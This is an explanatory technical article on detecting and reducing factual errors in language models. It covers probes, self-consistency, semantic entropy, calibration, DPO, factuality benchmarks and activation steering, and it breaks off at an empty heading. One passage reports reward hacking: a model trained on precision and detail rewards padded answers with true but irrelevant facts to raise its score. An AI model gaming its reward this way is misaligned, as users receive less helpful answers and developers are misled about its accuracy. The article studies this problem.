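# Reducing factual errors in language models with internal signals and self-consistency

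## What hallucinations are and which signals can expose them

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as true. It is usually plausible and well written, so readers easily miss it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

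*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" more broadly, to cover both factuality hallucinations, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, and faithfulness hallucinations, in which the text departs from the user's instructions or from a document the user supplied. A summary can add something true that its source never mentions, so testing for faithfulness does not show whether a statement is true. From here on, "hallucination" means a false statement about the world.

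### How a model writes, and why it invents

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $s$ into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(s_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u/T)}$$

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt yields only one answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many answers. The temperature $T$ sets how random the draw is. For example, if three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of the top token rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2.

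The logits depend on the model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then fine-tune this base model on examples of instructions and good responses, and often train it further on judgements about which responses are better. Pretraining favours likely text, so the model learns facts only to the extent that the training text repeats them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", most of the probability falls on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Messi whichever profession the decoder picks.

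Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain statistical conditions a pretrained model invents facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected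 score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. A model can follow this rule only if something in it tracks how likely its answer is to be right.

### Signals inside the network

The most accessible internal signal is token probability. A sentence containing an improbable token is more likely to be false, as the John Smith case suggests. But token probability reflects uncertainty about the phrasing as well as the fact. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", even though all three name the same city.

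Other internal signals come from earlier in the computation. A language model passes each token through many layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers read these with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from texts whose truth they have already checked. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

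Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave early evidence that a model's internal signals can indicate whether its answers are correct. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters, with an added classifier, to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before proposing any answer. The predictions worked well on the kind of question used in training and partly carried over from trivia to mathematics and code, though the probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new tasks. In another test, they showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to the reply "True" also separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore state something false confidently while its activations and probabilities indicate that the answer is unreliable.

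Probes need labelled examples, and they tend to become less accurate on questions unlike those examples. Even a probe that predicts well shows only that the activations contain information about truth. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Features as Rewards* that to show the model uses this information when writing, researchers must change the activations and see the output change with them.

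### Signals from repeated answers

Self-consistency is the degree to which several answers sampled from one model to the same prompt agree. Methods that rely on it assume that true facts recur across samples while invented details vary. This is plausible because when the training text consistently gives one answer, the model puts nearly all the probability on it, and nearly every sample repeats it. Otherwise the probability spreads over many candidates and independent samples seldom agree, as with the three different birthdays generated for Kalai. The assumption can fail for widespread misconceptions, which concentrate probability on one answer just as facts do.

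SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul and colleagues, was an early application to free-form text. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. The researchers then sampled 20 more passages for each original at temperature 1 and measured how well these supported each original sentence. In the most accurate version, another language model compared the sentence with each sample and answered whether the sample supported it. On the resulting scale, 1 means a sentence was probably invented, and a sentence supported by five of the 20 samples would score 0.75.

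This version scored 93.4 at finding false sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The best use of GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5, and random guessing scored 73.0 because most of the sentences were false. At the harder task of finding accurate sentences, the method scored 67.1, against 54.0 for token probabilities and 27.0 for random guessing. So repeated answers carried information that token probabilities lacked, and the method needed neither a database nor access to the model's internals. But the evidence comes from one old model that produced mostly false sentences, and checking every sentence against every sample took about 38,000 comparisons.

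### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy condenses the spread of the answers into one number. The idea dates from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a detector. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

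$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights the answers by their probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a minor painter was born, and six answers name Leeds, three York and one Hull. Grouped by town, regardless of wording, the answers have an entropy of $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten different towns would give the maximum, $\ln 10$ or about 2.30. If all ten answers name Leeds, the entropy is 0, even if the painter was born elsewhere.

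Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method places more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a simple probe on the model's final activations. The gain over exact wordings comes entirely from grouping answers by meaning, but the grouping can go wrong. For example, it counted a disagreement when some answers gave the full date of a product launch and others gave only the year.

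Longer texts need another step, because two sampled biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers split a biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Self-consistency methods usually take five to ten times as much computation as a single answer, according to *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper made generation up to three times faster by reusing computation that the samples share. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched the original detector's quality with 59% of its samples, partly by drawing more for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. Reducing computation in these ways does not help when a model wrongly answers "Leeds" all ten times. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford statement (2024)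 that the original method does not catch consistent mistakes, which models do make.

### Calibration

To act on a signal, one must know what its values mean. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. A bin with 80% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 10 percentage points.

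A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust. A calibrated model also still makes confident errors, because one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is false.

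Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether agreement among a model's samples matches its accuracy. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones. The researchers attribute this to pretraining. If a model had 70% confidence on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most common answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. Later training on rewards or preferences doesn't encourage calibration in this way, and models that had gone through it were often overconfident. Reasoning at length before answering also worsened calibration. On school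 mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but well short of unanimous.

### Three uses of a signal

One use of these signals is to detect errors after the model has written its answer. A separate step flags doubtful claims or withholds the answer. This does not change the model, but it also does not supply the missing fact.

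Another way to reduce errors is to intervene while the model generates text, by shifting its activations or changing the probabilities used to choose each token. The weights stay the same, so the intervention is easy to remove. It needs access to the model's internals or to several samples, and it adds computation to each answer.

Training can also use the signal as a target, changing the model's weights so that it writes fewer falsehoods unaided. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) did this with automatically built comparisons between answers, and Prasad and colleagues used rewards computed by probes. Most of the extra computation then happens during training. However, the model may learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate.

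### Training on preferences and rewards

Much of this training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. Human labellers originally chose the preferred answer, but a factuality signal can also be used to pick the one with fewer doubtful claims. The standard approach fits a reward function $r$ to the pairs, assuming that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

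Reinforcement learning then has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, in which $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

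The second term, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. It is included because the reward is reliable only for text like the text it was fitted on, and because without this term the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers. The optimal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If two answers are equally likely under $\pi_{ref}$ and differ by one point of reward, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1.

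Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The rearranged formula contains a term that is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on the pairs:

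$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{ref}$, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in each update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting still applies, through the reference model. The loss does not measure whether an answer is true, so if the signal that built the pair preferred a false answer, DPO makes that answer more likely.

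DPO can also make the signal itself less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and that fine-tuned version after DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. Agreement among samples may therefore be a worse guide to accuracy after DPO than it was when the preference pairs were built.

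## How factual errors are counted in biographies and question answering

To show that a method reduces hallucinations, researchers have to count false statements, which is hard in long texts. A biography can contain dozens of facts, and if graders mark the whole text right or wrong, a biography with one mistaken date scores the same as one that is entirely invented. Grading each sentence is also too coarse, since Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into atomic claims, which state one fact each, and reported factual precision, the share of those claims that are correct.

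### FActScore step by step

The prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Responses in which the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, drop out at this point. A language model then breaks each remaining biography into atomic claims. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her country of birth, her profession and her prizes. A checker looks for each claim in Wikipedia and marks it as supported or not. The score of a biography $y$ is

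$$f(y) = \frac{\text{supported claims in } y}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. A biography with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, scores 0.8.

In the original study, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and hired freelancers to correct the machine-made lists of claims. Other freelancers then checked and labelled each claim, and the whole process cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. Precision also fell towards the end of each biography. The researchers suggest this is because widely repeated facts, such as nationality, tend to come first, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

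Unsupported claims may not be false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were mostly claims that Wikipedia would be expected to mention but didn't, such as that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charity. Three were labelling mistakes. Claims irrelevant to the prompt also lower the score. Perplexity copied so much irrelevant material from its search results that excluding those claims would raise its score to about 85%.

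Because human checking is expensive, later papers use an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, shows them to a language model together with the claim, and asks whether the claim is true. The score depends heavily on the checker. On the same ChatGPT biographies, humans gave a score of 58.3%, while the retrieval-based checkers that Min and colleagues tried gave scores from 53.6% to 75.4%. The best one came within half a point of the human score, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in the total. A checker built on ChatGPT judged individual claims better than one built on the smaller Llama model, yet it often estimated the overall score less accurately because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

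### Why biography scores differ between papers

Biographies became the standard task because their facts are specific and seldom a matter of opinion. Their subjects also vary widely in nationality, profession and fame, and Wikipedia covers them fairly well, with few contradictions. But papers that report results on "biographies" may use quite different tests.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* used short model-written biographies of 355 well-known people, 59 of whom were used for testing. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a version of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking judged them. Since ChatGPT's precision varied by 64 percentage points between common and rare names, the choice of people alone could change a score substantially. Du and colleagues' test covers only computer scientists and requires a list of five achievements. Such a list gives a model fewer chances to make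 errors than a biography with 35 claims, and it requires a different kind of fact.

Using the same names does not make scores from different studies comparable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, gave the original 183 names to DeepSeek-V3 and measured 39.8% precision, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT in 2023. They used VeriScore, a newer metric that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search. Because the two studies used different claims, evidence and judges, we cannot tell from these scores which model is more accurate. It is safest to compare scores only within one paper, where every method is tested with the same people, prompt and checker.

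### Counting what a text leaves out

Precision does not measure omissions. In the FActScore study, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had about 40% precision, but Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Vicuna therefore gave roughly 18 correct facts per biography, and Alpaca roughly seven. Min and colleagues also describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentions her exclusion from the succession but does not explain how she became queen. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside precision.

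Factual recall measures how many correct facts a text supplies, but nobody can list every fact that belongs in a good answer. Wei and colleagues had to deal with this in LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote about particular concepts and objects, each calling for several paragraphs. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they set a target $K$, the number of supported facts beyond which a user no longer cares about getting more. If a response contains $C$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

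$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is zero if no claim has support. Suppose $K$ is 64. A response with 40 correct claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.625, which gives a score of 0.70. A response with ten claims, all correct, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, and scores 0.27.

Up to the target, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true exceeds half the current score. The response that scores 0.70 would gain from any extra claim with more than a 35% chance of being true. F1@K can therefore reward a model for adding claims that are more likely false than true.

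The ranking also depends on $K$. At a target of ten, the short response scores 1.0 and the long one 0.89. *VERISCORE* (2024), the paper that introduced VeriScore, sets $K$ for each subject area to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models tested, so a model's score can change when other models are added to the comparison. Chen and colleagues call the constant "semi-arbitrary" and instead report the number of supported claims, which readers must weigh against precision. Across six test sets, the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 27.3 supported claims at 38.3% precision, and the comparable non-reasoning model Qwen-2.5-32B averaged 21.9 at 51.4%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed target with a list of reference facts for each question, extracted from retrieved documents. Recall then depends on which facts are present as well as how many, though a poor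 search would weaken the list.

### What happens when precision becomes the reward

The gap between precision and usefulness matters most when precision is the training target. A response with a single correct fact has perfect precision, and it is much easier to produce than one with 50 facts and no mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train for factual precision tended to produce shorter, less detailed responses. DPO can also teach a model to be brief, because the more accurate response in a preference pair is often shorter, having omitted false statements. In their own DPO experiment, Chen and colleagues used only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

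A model rewarded for both detail and precision can still score well by giving correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

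The researchers measured this effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on different combinations of three rewards. The precision reward was $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The detail reward grew with the logarithm of $F$. The relevance reward went to answers that a language model preferred to a reference answer. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, so a win rate below 50% means the answers had become less helpful.

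| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row is the least helpful because it padded its answers with true but general statements, although it would rank first on precision and detail alone. The relevance reward lowered precision by about six points compared with that row and brought the win rate back above 50%.

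Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. The 1 added to the denominator may be part of the reason, since one correct claim out of one scores only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though in different implementations, and had no human check the results, so some of the improvement in precision may be specific to VeriScore. A reward that averages a model's own confidence over all the claims in a text has a similar weakness, because the model can raise it by keeping only the safest claims.

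### Short questions with known answers

Question-answering tests avoid the problem of extracting claims. TriviaQA, from 2017, collects questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Natural Questions, from 2019, pairs real Google search queries with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. Both sets come with documents that contain the answers, but hallucination researchers usually withhold them so that the model has to answer from memory.

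TruthfulQA, from 2021, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and law, that invite answers many people wrongly believe. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular false answer is that you get arthritis. In the free-answer version, a judge rates each answer for truth and for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that always declines to answer gets a perfect score for truth and zero for informativeness. The multiple-choice versions use the probabilities the model assigns to listed answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the average share of probability that falls on true answers. A good TruthfulQA score shows that a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, which is a different skill from recalling obscure facts such as a little-known person's birthplace.

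Researchers have often scored TriviaQA and Natural Questions by exact match. A program converts the model's answer to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and compares the result with a list of accepted answers. If the list for the author of *Frankenstein* contains only "Mary Shelley", the program rejects "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley". A looser rule that accepts any response containing a listed answer also accepts "Mary Shelley or Lord Byron". Lists also go out of date, for example when a question asks who currently holds an office. These flaws can distort research on hallucination signals. For example, if a model gives a correct but unlisted answer in all ten samples, exact match counts it as a confident error.

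Newer tests use a language model to grade answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Such graders handle wording better, but Kalai and colleagues warn that they sometimes accept a wrong answer.

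By 2024 the older sets had also become too easy for leading models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) calls TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated and introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, of which GPT-4o answered less than half correctly. The paper leaves open whether improvement on short answers carries over to long texts. One reason to doubt that it carries over fully is that precision falls towards the end of FActScore biographies.

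### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention earns no more credit than a mistake. A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

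A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is greater than zero when $p(1+L) > L$, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A penalty of one point raises the confidence needed to answer to 50%, and a penalty of three raises it to 75%, while the nine-point penalty in the earlier example required 90%. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit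 of a lift. Stating the scoring rule in each question, which they now call an open rubric, lets a model adjust to the stakes.

Their experiment shows how whether a method looks useful can depend on the scoring rule. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions and added a self-consistency check. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average score per question before and after adding the check, when the question did not mention the scoring rule.

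| Model | Accuracy | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Accuracy fell for every model while the penalised score rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Subtracting the penalised score from accuracy gives the share of questions answered wrongly. For GPT-5, this share fell from 44% to 14%, while the share answered correctly fell by seven percentage points. The remaining 14% are mistakes on which the two samples agreed, and a check of this kind cannot remove them.

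When the question stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. This is evidence of overconfidence, since the instructions told them exactly when to abstain. The researchers acknowledge a drawback of this open rubric. Users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

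### Leading models in late 2026

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each incorrect answer, so its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones and runs from −100 to 100. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used an automated system to write the benchmark's original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools and are instructed in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong.

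In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their wrong answers offset this advantage.

Scores have risen sharply since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions that had become easy for the models. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Memorised test questions probably do not explain these results, because across 86 models the scores on published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

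The ranking still depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would outrank Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. With a nine-point penalty and the same answers, Carbon's score would stay above zero and Fable 5.1's would fall far below it, though both models might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

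Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get fully right. A model that knows little can still reach a very low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer. On an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Scores on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, can depend heavily on a model's willingness to guess. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test's main score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. As with F1@K, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku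 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it received no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026 Epoch AI has told every model to give its best guess, which cut abstentions from an average of 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Its figures now measure what models can recall, and AA-Omniscience remains the better test of whether they decline to answer when they do not know.

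## Steering activations and contrasting layers: ITI and DoLa

In 2023, two groups published methods that use internal signals to change an answer while the model is writing it. Inference-time intervention, or ITI, adds a fixed vector to some of the model's activations. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. Both methods greatly improved the TruthfulQA scores of Meta's first Llama models. On newer models, DoLa has mostly brought small gains, no change, or losses.

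### How ITI finds and adds a direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) started from the finding that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. This gap overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe would score 50% by guessing. Still, it suggested that the activations held information that did not reach the output.

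The researchers looked for this information in LLaMA-7B's attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add their results to the activations passing through the network. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The researchers gave it 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, with each answer labelled true or false, and recorded every head's output at the last token. They then trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs. Many probes did no better than chance on the remaining fifth, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

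ITI changes only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main experiment. For each head, the researchers averaged the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false answers, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. During generation, ITI shifts the head's output in this direction at every token:

$$\tilde{z}_h = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the usual output of head $h$, and $\tilde{z}_h$ is the shifted output that replaces it. The vector $\theta_h$ is the direction of the shift, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main experiment uses $\alpha = 15$, which shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations. The added term is the same for every token, so developers can store it in the model in advance, and ITI then needs almost no extra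 computation.

### What ITI achieved

The main measure on TruthfulQA was the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores. With directions learned from 5% of the questions, ITI raised this product from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B. Putting example questions with true answers in the prompt worked better, reaching 49.5%, and adding ITI to that prompt raised the score to 51.4%. The largest gain was for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% with directions learned from half of the questions and tested on the other half.

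A control experiment showed that the direction of the shift matters. Shifting the same kind of activations in a random direction gave 31.2%, barely above the unmodified model, while the true-minus-false direction gave 42.3% under the same procedure. A probe alone cannot provide this kind of causal evidence. Later researchers also used steering to test whether a model encodes an answer that it does not output.

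Stronger steering makes a model more cautious as well as more truthful. As Li and colleagues increased $\alpha$, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score fell beyond a certain strength. For Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

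The labels also came from questions about popular misconceptions, so the direction might capture scepticism towards common beliefs more than knowledge of facts. To check this, the researchers applied the same directions to Natural Questions and TriviaQA without further tuning. An answer counted as correct if the model assigned a higher probability to it than to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The directions therefore helped somewhat on other factual questions, though choosing between two answers is much easier than producing one.

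### How DoLa contrasts layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) uses a different internal signal, which requires no probe. In its example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is a plausible continuation at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows in the later layers. If facts tend to affect the prediction late, the increase in a token's probability across those layers may be a better guide to truth than its final probability.

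A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into logits. DoLa applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so each yields its own probabilities for the next token. Let $q_N$ be the final layer's distribution and $q_j$ that of an earlier layer $j$. DoLa measures how far apart they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_N \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_j \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N + q_j)$$

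The divergence is zero for identical distributions and reaches $\ln 2$ when they have no tokens in common. For each token, DoLa searches a chosen range of layers and picks the layer $M$ with the largest divergence. Chuang and colleagues based this rule on how LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle of the network.

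DoLa then subtracts the early layer's log-probability from the final layer's:

$$F(v) = \begin{cases} \log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v) & \text{if } q_N(v) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A softmax turns these scores into the probabilities used for decoding. The condition is a plausibility filter that excludes any token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the highest.

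Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | $F(v)$ | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.86 |

Greedy decoding from the final layer would choose "Seattle". DoLa chooses "Olympia" because its probability grew sevenfold, while that of "Seattle" hardly changed. Without the filter, a nonsense token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would beat both cities because of its hundredfold growth. The filter removes such a token because its final probability is below 0.045.

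DoLa can fail when the early layer already favors the correct token. If the early layer had given "Olympia" a probability of 0.35, the score for "Olympia" would be zero and "Seattle" would win. DoLa also boosts a false answer that gains probability in later layers as much as a true one. If the early layer gives every token the same probability, the subtraction shifts all scores equally and the ranking doesn't change.

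### DoLa's original results

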